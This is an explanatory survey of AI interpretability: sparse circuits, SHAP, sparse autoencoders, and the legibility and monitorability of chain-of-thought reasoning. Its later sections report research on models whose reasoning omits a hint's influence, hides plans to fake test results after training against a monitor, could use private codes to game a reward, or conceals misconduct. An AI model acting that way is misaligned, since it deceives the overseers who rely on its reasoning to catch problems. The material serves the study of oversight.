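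The team hopes to use sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. They trained a sparse model with "bridges" that translate activations between it and an existing ordinary model. They then changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. Two tests are not much evidence, but this is probably the most useful direction for the method, since a sparse chatbot would cost 100 times as much to run, which is too much for practical use.

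The best evidence that these circuits explain the model's behavior comes from a task about nested lists, in which the model has to write one closing bracket or two. The circuit estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This average gets diluted as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. Both this model and ordinary models of similar ability did fail. Predicting a mistake nobody had noticed is much stronger support for an explanation than merely sounding sensible. However, the team worked through just three tasks by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

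### A small circuit can be the wrong one

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. Drori also found that the circuits often didn't match what the full models were doing.

As a check, Drori ran the pruning program on a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which the model had no reason to have learned. The program found a circuit with about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. If the program can find a small circuit for something the model doesn't do, finding a small circuit is weak evidence that the model uses it.

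Another check used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". In the examples given to the pruning program, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model got about 81% of those sentences right, so it must have been using the first rule. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times from different starting points, and many runs returned a circuit that used only the second rule. A researcher who relied on that circuit would misunderstand how the model chooses the pronoun, even if they understood the circuit perfectly.

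Drori blames the pruning program and doesn't think these results count against sparse training. The program searches for small circuits that do the task well, but it doesn't select for faithfulness. Drori also set the removed parts to zero, where Gao and colleagues had used averages, because zeros gave smaller circuits. Using averages might have made the circuits more faithful, but it gave circuits of around 100 parts for matching a pronoun to a name, which is a lot to read.

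Gao and colleagues found that deleting a circuit's parts from the full model makes it much worse at the task. This shows that the parts matter, but not that they do the same job in the full model as in the pruned one, and Drori found several that did not. The 16-fold figure is therefore good evidence that sparse models have smaller circuits by this measure, but much weaker evidence that people understand the models 16 times better, or even correctly.

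### Building in parts that mean something

Instead of removing connections, a developer can change what each unit of the network computes. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, builds transformers out of logical operations. Each unit in the neuron layers computes two values, $A$ and $B$, that lie between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). It then outputs either

$$A \times B \quad \text{("A and B")} \qquad \text{or} \qquad A \times (1 - B) \quad \text{("A but not B")}$$

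These are only readable if $A$ and $B$ stay close to 0 or 1, so training includes a penalty of $v(1-v)$ on each value $v$, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at either end. The first attempt went badly. Only 2% of the values in the neuron layers ended up as usable detectors, and the model became much worse at predicting the last word of a passage. The reason is in the algebra. If $\mu$ is a value's average over many inputs, then

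$$\text{average of } v(1-v) = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{variance}$$

The penalty is zero for a value that switches between 0 and 1 depending on the input, but also for a value stuck at 1. Most of the values got stuck because that was easier. Oskin added a second penalty for values that hardly vary, and the model's predictions recovered. After a further change, which let each unit blend its logical operation with an ordinary one, 78% of the values in the neuron layers and 50% of those in the attention layers were detectors.

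Oskin calls a value legible, in a narrow technical sense, if it varies with the input and is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 more than half the time. Nobody tested whether people could read these values. The count is also fragile, because many values are just above the cut-off for variation, and the percentage that qualify can change by tens of points during training.

Finding out what a detector means is harder. Oskin tried to decode the output of each unit in the neuron layers into words, and 39% of the units gave a recognisable category. A second decoding method raised this to 65%. The remaining units may respond to patterns that help predict text but that no human language has a word for. If so, a network made only of clean detectors could still be impossible to explain in ordinary words.

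In favourable cases, a prediction can be traced to a small number of components. After "The cat is much bigger", the model predicts "than". Oskin traces this mostly to three components: a unit that responds to words like "longer" and "more", an attention component that picks up "bigger", and another unit that responds to "more", "less" and "weaker". About 15 components effectively contribute to the prediction, compared with about 1,200 in a conventional model of the same size. But after "They will never", the prediction was spread over hundreds of components.

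The version that gave the list of 15 had another training penalty, which discouraged units from being active together. The penalty made the model much easier to edit, because changing a concept meant changing one unit instead of a median of 562. But it also lowered the share of detectors from about 78% to 62%, so even different kinds of interpretability can conflict.

Oskin reports that the method loses no quality compared with a conventional model, which would make it a much better trade-off than weight sparsity. It is too early to rely on this finding, because the models have 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and each result comes from a single training run. Training also becomes unstable once more than about half of a neuron layer consists of purely logical operations, so the method makes models partly legible at best.

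Designers of concept bottleneck models choose named concepts in advance, which avoids the problem of naming what a network has learned afterwards. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the models under that name in 2020. A bottleneck model for knee X-rays first predicts a list of concepts that doctors use, such as bone spurs, and then uses only that list to grade the severity of the arthritis. If the model wrongly reports a bone spur, a doctor can correct it and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues found that these models were competitive with ordinary networks at grading X-rays and identifying birds.

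How much accuracy the model loses depends on its concept list. Somebody has to choose the concepts and label them in the training images, and the model can't use an important sign that isn't on the list. If the model reports concepts as scores, other information can still get past the bottleneck, because small differences, such as between 0.71 and 0.74 for "bone spur", can encode something unrelated. Restricting each answer to yes or no prevents most of this leakage but discards the model's confidence. The approach is hard even to begin for open-ended text, because nobody can list every concept that a general language model might need.

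### Approximating one decision

The easiest way to explain an existing network is to treat it as a black box and observe how its output changes when the input changes. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods of this kind.

LIME, which dates from 2016, fits a simple model around a single case. Suppose the bank wants to explain the refused applicant's score of 570. LIME creates thousands of slightly altered versions of her application, runs them all through the network, and fits a short points table to the results, giving the most weight to the versions most like her own. In symbols, it looks for a simple model $g$ that makes

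$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

as small as possible. Here $f$ is the network, $z$ is an altered application, $\pi(z)$ is larger for applications closer to hers, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity.

A local explanation approximates the network's behaviour near one case, and someone has to decide how far "near" extends. If a bank's network ignores small changes in an applicant's income but responds to large ones, a table of weights fitted to a narrow neighbourhood gives income no weight, while one fitted to a wide neighbourhood gives it a lot. Both tables are correct for their own neighbourhoods, and the bank's settings determine which one the applicant receives.

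SHAP, from 2017, gives each fact a share of the gap between two scores, and the shares add up even when the facts interact. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a total fairly. Take an invented network in which only two facts matter:

| Late payments | Irregular income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 620 |
| Yes | No | 610 |
| No | Yes | 615 |
| Yes | Yes | 570 |

The applicant has both late payments and irregular income, so she scores 50 points below an applicant with neither, who scores 620. Late payments alone lower the score by 10 points and irregular income alone lowers it by 5, which leaves 35 points unexplained. SHAP adds the facts in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Late payments lower the score by 10 points if added first and 45 if added second, so their share is 27.5. Irregular income lowers it by 5 or 40, so its share is 22.5, and the two shares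 add up to 50.

But no change to her application moves the score by 27.5 points. If she had no late payments, she would gain 45 points and reach 615, which is enough for the loan. The SHAP figure suggests she would reach only 597.5 and still be refused. The shares divide the gap exactly but are wrong as advice, so a letter that listed them without explanation would probably mislead her.

Both methods can also produce applications that would never occur, such as one from a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, because they mix and alter facts. The network never learned how to handle such applications, so its answers may be arbitrary, yet they count towards the explanation. Exact SHAP values for 200 facts would also require more combinations than any computer could try, so programs generally have to estimate them.

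Neither method looks at how the network computed its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats such methods separately from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computation itself.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations of the first in a more readable form. Suppose one layer of a language model produces 1,000 numbers for each token. The autoencoder turns these into a list of, say, 16,000 features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then tries to rebuild the original 1,000 numbers from that list. With luck, each feature stands for one thing, such as legal language or the city of Paris. A simple version of its training minimises

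$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where $x$ is the original set of activations, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt set and the $f_i$ are the features. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. Raising $\lambda$ gives shorter lists that people can read more easily, but they rebuild the activations less accurately. It is the loan letter's problem again, with features in place of reasons.

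The autoencoder describes the language model without changing how it works. To see how much the description leaves out, researchers replace the model's original activations with the rebuilt ones and measure how much worse its predictions get. Reporting the result as a percentage can make it look very good. For example, if a hypothetical model has a loss of 2.0 normally, 2.2 with rebuilt activations, and 8.0 with the layer removed, the autoencoder recovers 97% of the loss caused by removing the layer. But for a large language model, a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.2 is a serious drop in performance.

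OpenAI researchers used a more informative scale in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When GPT-4 ran on activations rebuilt from those features, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore left out a substantial part of what made GPT-4 better than the weaker model, and someone who inspected only the features would not see it.

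Barez and colleagues list several problems with the features themselves, among them that some never activate, some are duplicates, and some change when training restarts from a different random seed. This last problem makes it harder to claim that the features are the model's real concepts, since two equally good autoencoders can produce different sets of features.

The need for autoencoders is also less clear than it used to be. Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) that a model's ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do. If that holds up, researchers could trace circuits in the original neurons and avoid the autoencoder's reconstruction error, though each neuron might still be harder to put into words than an autoencoder feature.

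### Tracing the steps behind an answer

Features show what information is present at some point in a network. To follow the steps from question to answer, researchers also need to know how the features affect each other. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built a replacement for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The replacement imitates the model's neurons using 30 million features that are easier to read. For each prompt, the team drew a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

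Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. To test this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a graph alone, because it shows that the original model uses something like the Texas step. (The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, so the model was doing both.)

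The method still leaves a lot out. The replacement doesn't match the original exactly, so the team adds a correction for each prompt that nobody can interpret. The replacement also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases are successes, and that even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Gao and colleagues cite this kind of limitation as a reason to train sparse models, since an explanation based on a replacement may partly describe the replacement rather than the original.

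### Descriptions in ordinary words

A graph of features only helps people if each feature has a label, and with millions of features nobody can write the labels by hand. Researchers therefore ask a language model to do it. They usually show the model examples of text that activate a neuron, ask what the examples have in common, and test whether the description predicts the neuron's activity on other text. OpenAI tried this in 2023 on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

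Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, apply a stricter test to single weights. They remove one weight, see which predictions change, and ask a language model for a short rule describing where the weight matters. One such rule was that the weight matters at the words "import" and "from" in Python code. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies, which must undo at least 75% of the effect of removing it. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply must undo no more than 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of the text, which excludes rules so broad that they would always pass.

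The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights whose description passed. The last column counts only weights whose description passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
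| Ordinary, mixed text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories make the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training text. Between them, sparsity raised the reliable rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. A description can easily look right without being reliable. In the ordinary model trained on mixed text, 12% of weights had a description that fitted the text it was based on (first column), but almost none of these descriptions were reliable.

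These rates probably underestimate how many weights have a simple role. The rules could only refer to a few nearby words, so a weight that matters "inside an open quotation" would fail even though that is a clear description. The rates also rose, in some cases by a lot, when a stronger language model wrote the rules. But a passing rule only describes when a weight matters, not what it does there. Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the non-zero weights had no short description that anyone could rely on.

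### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Asking the model itself is a much easier way to get an explanation in words. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model how it had worked out a sum, and could compare its explanation with the computation, which they had also traced.

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. Researchers found that the model uses two parallel routes to get there. One estimates the size of the answer, treating the numbers as roughly 36 and roughly 60 and arriving at something around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

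When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its output described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens to get 9. This explanation is clear and fluent, and its steps are arithmetically correct and lead to the right answer, but they differ from the computation the researchers traced. That computation has no carrying step. It estimates the sum roughly and, in parallel, works out the last digit exactly.

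Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. Its training text contains many human explanations of carrying the one, and it learned to produce similar text. It learned to add by getting better at predicting answers, and nothing forced its explanation to match the method it developed. The traced account of that method is partial because it comes from the replacement model, but the researchers tested its main steps by changing features in the original model.

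The explanation's arithmetic is correct, so checking it for errors would not have revealed its mismatch with the model's method. That mismatch would matter to someone trying to predict what the model will do next. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so a person who believed the explanation would expect the model to add two 30-digit numbers as reliably as two short ones. A rough estimate combined with an exact last digit gives no reason to expect that, because most digits of a 30-digit sum lie between the leading digits the estimate provides and the last one.

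## Written reasoning: what it costs to make it readable and checkable

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59 after it had given the answer, so the explanation could be wrong without affecting the answer. Unlike a refusal letter or a SHAP value, a chain of thought comes before the answer and feeds into it, so writing out the steps can make a model more accurate as well as easier to follow. These two goals can conflict when developers train the model further, because the text that helps a model most isn't always the easiest for people to read.

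### Why written steps help

A transformer passes information through its layers from first to last and then produces a token. The number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out in a row. To do more, it has to write something down and run again with that text as part of its input. For example, a model multiplying 17 × 24 × 13 can write down 408, the product of the first two numbers, and then multiply 408 by 13, instead of having to do both multiplications in a single pass.

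*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by about 40 researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They conclude that a transformer has to use its own text as working memory when a task is hard enough. They also expect people to be able to read that text by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words in their ordinary sense. Models of the time showed this tendency, but a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings.

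A model can solve easier tasks without writing out its reasoning, so it doesn't need any steps it does write. Training can remove these steps more easily than ones the model needs, which is a risk for anyone who relies on reading them. Even on hard tasks, the model may need to write out only some of its reasoning and can do the rest inside the network.

### Training on answers alone

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, clear reasoning and garbled reasoning that reach the same answer get the same reward. Korbak and colleagues contrast this training with earlier chatbot training, where people wrote or rated nearly all of the data.

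In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model called R1-Zero with one reward for correct answers and another for putting its reasoning between the right tags. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also reasoned at greater length and went back over earlier steps more often. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. DeepSeek suggests that the languages were mixed because the base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages.

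For R1, the model it meant people to use, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$\text{reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

If 180 of the 200 words in a chain of thought are in the target language, the model receives a reward of 0.9 on top of its other rewards. This measures a narrow part of readability. With English as the target, a clear proof written half in Chinese would score 0.5, lower than a page of English nonsense, which would score 1.

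DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, the model's language stayed consistent and its maths scores were about the same, but its coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the slightly lower coding scores because people prefer text they can read. The comparison is fair, but it covers only one small model, and R1 is nearly a hundred times larger.

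It is tempting to get a figure for R1 itself by comparing it with R1-Zero. DeepSeek built R1 in stages, starting from a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the examples | R1 after training with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
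| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The final R1 is 9 points behind R1-Zero on CNMO and 4 behind on GPQA, but well ahead on coding and instruction following. DeepSeek attributes the low scores in the second column to too few examples. The stages differed in so many ways that the table can't show how much making the reasoning readable lowered the scores.

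Other work suggests that the effect of restricting a model to one language varies with the task. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested QwQ-32B-Preview, another model that mixes Chinese and English. Forcing it to use only Chinese on Chinese prompts cut its accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, by 5.6 percentage points. On Gaokao Cloze, where the model does better in Chinese than in English, the same restriction raised accuracy.

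When people use a model in a language other than English, its reasoning may switch to a different language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that as reinforcement learning proceeds, a model's reasoning drifts back to the language that dominated its original training text. In *Think Natively* (2025), a small model trained without a reward for using the question's language became more accurate but answered every question in English. A bilingual reader or a translation program can mostly solve this problem, but neither can help when the reasoning no longer makes sense in any language.

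### A game between a prover and a verifier

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a model trained on school maths problems and rewarded only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, began to work through each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. As the model's training went on, they became slower and less accurate, most of all on the problems the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

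Legibility is the degree to which a reader can follow and check a solution. To preserve it, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between two models. The prover writes solutions. The verifier is much smaller, with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in the main experiment, and scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Each round of the game goes like this:

1. The team trains a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
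2. It freezes the verifier and trains the prover, whose prompt assigns it one of two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. The sneaky prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. It adds the new solutions to the training data for the next verifier.

The sneaky role is meant to make the verifier harder to fool. A weak verifier might give high scores to any solution that looks orderly, and the helpful prover could then earn reward for appearance alone. Once the verifier has been trained on many orderly solutions with a planted mistake, looking orderly is no longer enough, and the helpful prover has to write steps that can be checked. The team hoped that steps a much weaker model can check would also be easy for a person in a hurry to check.

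The exact reward explains some of what followed. For each group of solutions to the same problem in the same role, the program subtracts the group's average verifier score. If $v$ is what remains, the reward is:

| Solution | $v$ above zero | $v$ zero or below |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and correct | $+v$ | $-1$ |
| Helpful but incorrect | $-v$ | $-1$ |
| Sneaky and incorrect | $+v$ | $-1$ |
| Sneaky but correct | $-v$ | $-1$ |

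Under these rules, a helpful prover that writes a correct solution the verifier finds unconvincing gets −1, while an incorrect solution with $v = 0.2$ loses only 0.2. The reward therefore prioritises convincing the verifier over being correct. The team also tried a reward that prioritised correctness, but the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. The team suspects that the two roles settled into different styles, which a verifier could tell apart without checking any maths. Some of the method's loss of accuracy may therefore come from this particular reward rather than from legibility itself.

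The size of the verifier also mattered. When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced a weak prover. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. With verifiers between these sizes, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find errors that got past the verifier.

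In the main human test, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgments. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the original model, and its solutions were as easy to check, though no easier. The game preserved the legibility that training on answers alone had destroyed.

Kirchner and colleagues also report that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which would suggest that small verifiers and hurried people miss the same errors. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot in which 10 contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have changed their scores. The team calls the pilot potentially flawed.

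### The legibility tax and how to avoid it

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained on correct answers alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model, which means the helpful prover made twice as many mistakes.

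Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much better it makes people at catching mistakes. Suppose they catch a quarter of the errors in the illegible solutions. Of 100 solutions, 20 are wrong, so 15 wrong answers get through. The legible model gets 40 wrong, so people would have to catch at least 25 of those, or about 63%, to let through no more than 15. They would also end up with 60 right answers instead of 80. At these hypothetical catch rates, legibility is a poor choice for someone who just wants the answers to a maths exercise. It makes more sense where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than having no answer.

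Kirchner and colleagues thought their figure might be too pessimistic, because the same text had to serve as the model's working and as a proof for the reader. They suggested leaving the working unchanged and training a second model to turn it into a proof.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver for correct answers only and then freeze it. A separate translator takes the solver's solution and rewrites it so that a small verifier can check it. If the translator changes the answer, it gets a penalty. If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator also loses reward for making it convincing, so it shouldn't learn to dress up mistakes. A sneaky translator again supplies convincing errors to train the verifier. (It receives the correct answer, to save it from having to solve the problem before getting it wrong.)

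| Model | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation reduced accuracy very little. The translated text was also shorter and better organised, which is encouraging. But Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, so we don't yet know whether readers can find the mistakes in them.

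The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because Kim and Lee used much weaker models than Kirchner and colleagues, and the ordinary game lost 35 points in their work against 20 in Kirchner's. They add that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of the loss. If so, letting a model reason freely and then write up the result, as developers also do when they need a fixed output format, might remove much of the loss without a separate translator.

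Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the solver's answer, even if the solver used quite different reasoning to reach it. This definition is adequate for a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. But a translation that is faithful in this sense doesn't show whether the solver cheated.

### Readable reasoning can leave out the real reason

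Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by adding a hint to the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, say C. If the model's answer changes from B to C, the hint probably caused the change. Faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Reasoning that justifies C on its merits without mentioning the hint leaves out a cause of the answer, however sensible it sounds. The test is attractive because researchers added the cause themselves and don't have to trace the network's computation to find it.

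Anthropic researchers ran an experiment of this kind on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites it, along with earlier work, as evidence that chains of thought can omit what influenced an answer and justify decisions after the fact. It is less clear how far this applies to harder work. Korbak and colleagues object that faithfulness tests typically use simple questions and don't separate reasoning the model needs to write from reasoning it writes by habit. A model doesn't need written reasoning to follow a hint, so it can easily leave the hint out.

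*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, from coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning behind the output. Reasoning that omits a hint the model used can be perfectly legible but have poor coverage. DeepSeek's language reward and the prover-verifier game both target legibility, and neither rewards a model for mentioning a hint.

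Written steps can also have little effect on the answer. Anwar and colleagues cut chains of thought off at successive points, had the model continue from each, and checked whether adding a passage changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1. When they tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, only 41.9% of its chains contained such a passage. The text as a whole may still have mattered, since many small effects can add up. But a reader who looks for the sentence that determined the answer will often pick one that hardly affected it.

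### Polish against candour

Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating, from its reasoning and actions. It decreases if developers reward reasoning for how it looks. Suppose a developer marks a model down whenever its reasoning contains a plan to fake a test result. The model can earn a better score either by not faking results or by faking them without writing down the plan. Researchers have found that training against a monitor can leave the bad behaviour in place while making it harder to see in the reasoning.

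Training R1-Zero on answers alone let its written reasoning become hard to read, but gave it no reward for leaving things out. A developer who wants to know what a model is doing may therefore prefer less readable reasoning.

OpenAI took this view. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company has tried to follow a rule against supervising the reasoning process. It also hid the reasoning in its first reasoning product, o1-preview, to avoid later pressure to supervise it. He says a secondary reason was to prevent distillation, where someone trains another model on the outputs.

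The policy of hiding the reasoning makes the system less explainable to its users in order to keep it explainable to its developer. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison complained that customers pay for reasoning tokens they never see. He also quotes OpenAI's explanation at the time, which begins by assuming that the hidden text is "faithful and legible". Hint experiments test that assumption, but users can't test it themselves because they can't read the text.

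Korbak and colleagues decline to say whether developers should show reasoning to users. Users could find and report problems, but a company that publishes the reasoning has legal and reputational reasons to make it look safe. DeepSeek's helpfulness grader read only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but its grader for harmful content also read the reasoning.

Hiding the written reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give polished answers may polish its reasoning too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists badly specified rewards as another cause of reasoning that is harder to monitor, and mentions cases where the chain of thought is accidentally included in grading.

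The position paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability falls during training, for example, they might release an earlier version of the model. But the researchers think a developer could reasonably supervise the reasoning if doing so made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor. They also worry about a false sense of safety, because written reasoning can look harmless when it leaves out the harmful part.

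A year later, Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, though doing so remains critical for studying models such as GPT-6 Astra. One reason he gives is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. He adds that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

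### Buying monitorability with computation

If larger models need to write less, a developer can use a smaller one and let it reason for longer. *Monitoring monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) examines this trade-off. The extra computation needed to match the larger model is called the monitorability tax.

Suppose the small model needs a tenth as much computation per token but has to write 20 times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. Each answer then takes twice as much computation. The legibility tax here is extra money and waiting time, rather than the wrong answers seen in the prover-verifier game. A bank could probably accept this for loan decisions, where a few extra seconds don't matter, but it would be harder to justify for a search engine. The method also fails on tasks the small model can't do however many tokens it writes. A contractor with 45 seconds won't be able to read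 20 times as much text, so the reader would usually have to be another AI system.

Commercial pressure works against readable, checkable reasoning. Reasoning tokens cost money, so developers train models to reason more briefly, and a model can shorten its text by dropping steps that a monitor needs.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar and colleagues propose training the reasoning after all, with a reward that doesn't depend on how it looks. The idea is that someone who has read a chain of thought should be better able to predict the output than someone who has only read the prompt. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward for chain $i$ is

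$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. Suppose there are two chains and the first leads to the one-token output "refuse". If "refuse" has a probability of 0.9 after the first chain and 0.1 after the second, the average is 0.5 and the reward is $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. If it has a probability of 0.9 after both, the reward is zero, because reading the chain adds nothing to what the prompt already told the reader.

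A model could cheat this reward with a private code, such as starting its reasoning with "Well" whenever it is about to refuse. To discourage this, the method penalizes changes in which outputs tend to follow a given chain of thought. Training also focuses on the less informative chains, because the average could otherwise rise while the worst ones stayed uninformative. No judge reads the reasoning, so the model can't learn to exploit a particular monitor's weaknesses.

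For one test, the team first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. A language model rated the monitorability of its reasoning from 0 to 4, and on GPQA Diamond the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Training with the new reward then won back part of the loss:

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
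| AIME (maths) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME held steady or improved. The recovery on GPQA Diamond was less than 0.2 on a four-point scale, so the exchange looks better in percentages than in absolute terms. A model, not a person, gave the ratings.

The results on safety are easier to interpret. Anwar and colleagues asked monitors to predict from partial reasoning whether a model's response to a harmful request would be safe. After training, the better monitor's balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on the HarmBench benchmark. On SORRY-Bench it rose from 64.5% to 69.8%, although the model gave unsafe responses about as often as before. That similar rate matters because a model can earn the reward either by revealing more about the same behaviour or by switching to behaviour that is easier to predict. In two models whose reasoning had concealed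 misconduct, monitors caught a larger share of it after training, but the models also misbehaved less, so they were probably doing both.

More informative reasoning also tended to be longer, which makes it more expensive to generate and slower to read. When the team applied the reward to the original GPT-OSS-120B, the average chain on GPQA Diamond grew from about 71 sentences to 115 at the looser of two settings. The share of chains with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose only from 41.9% to 45.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

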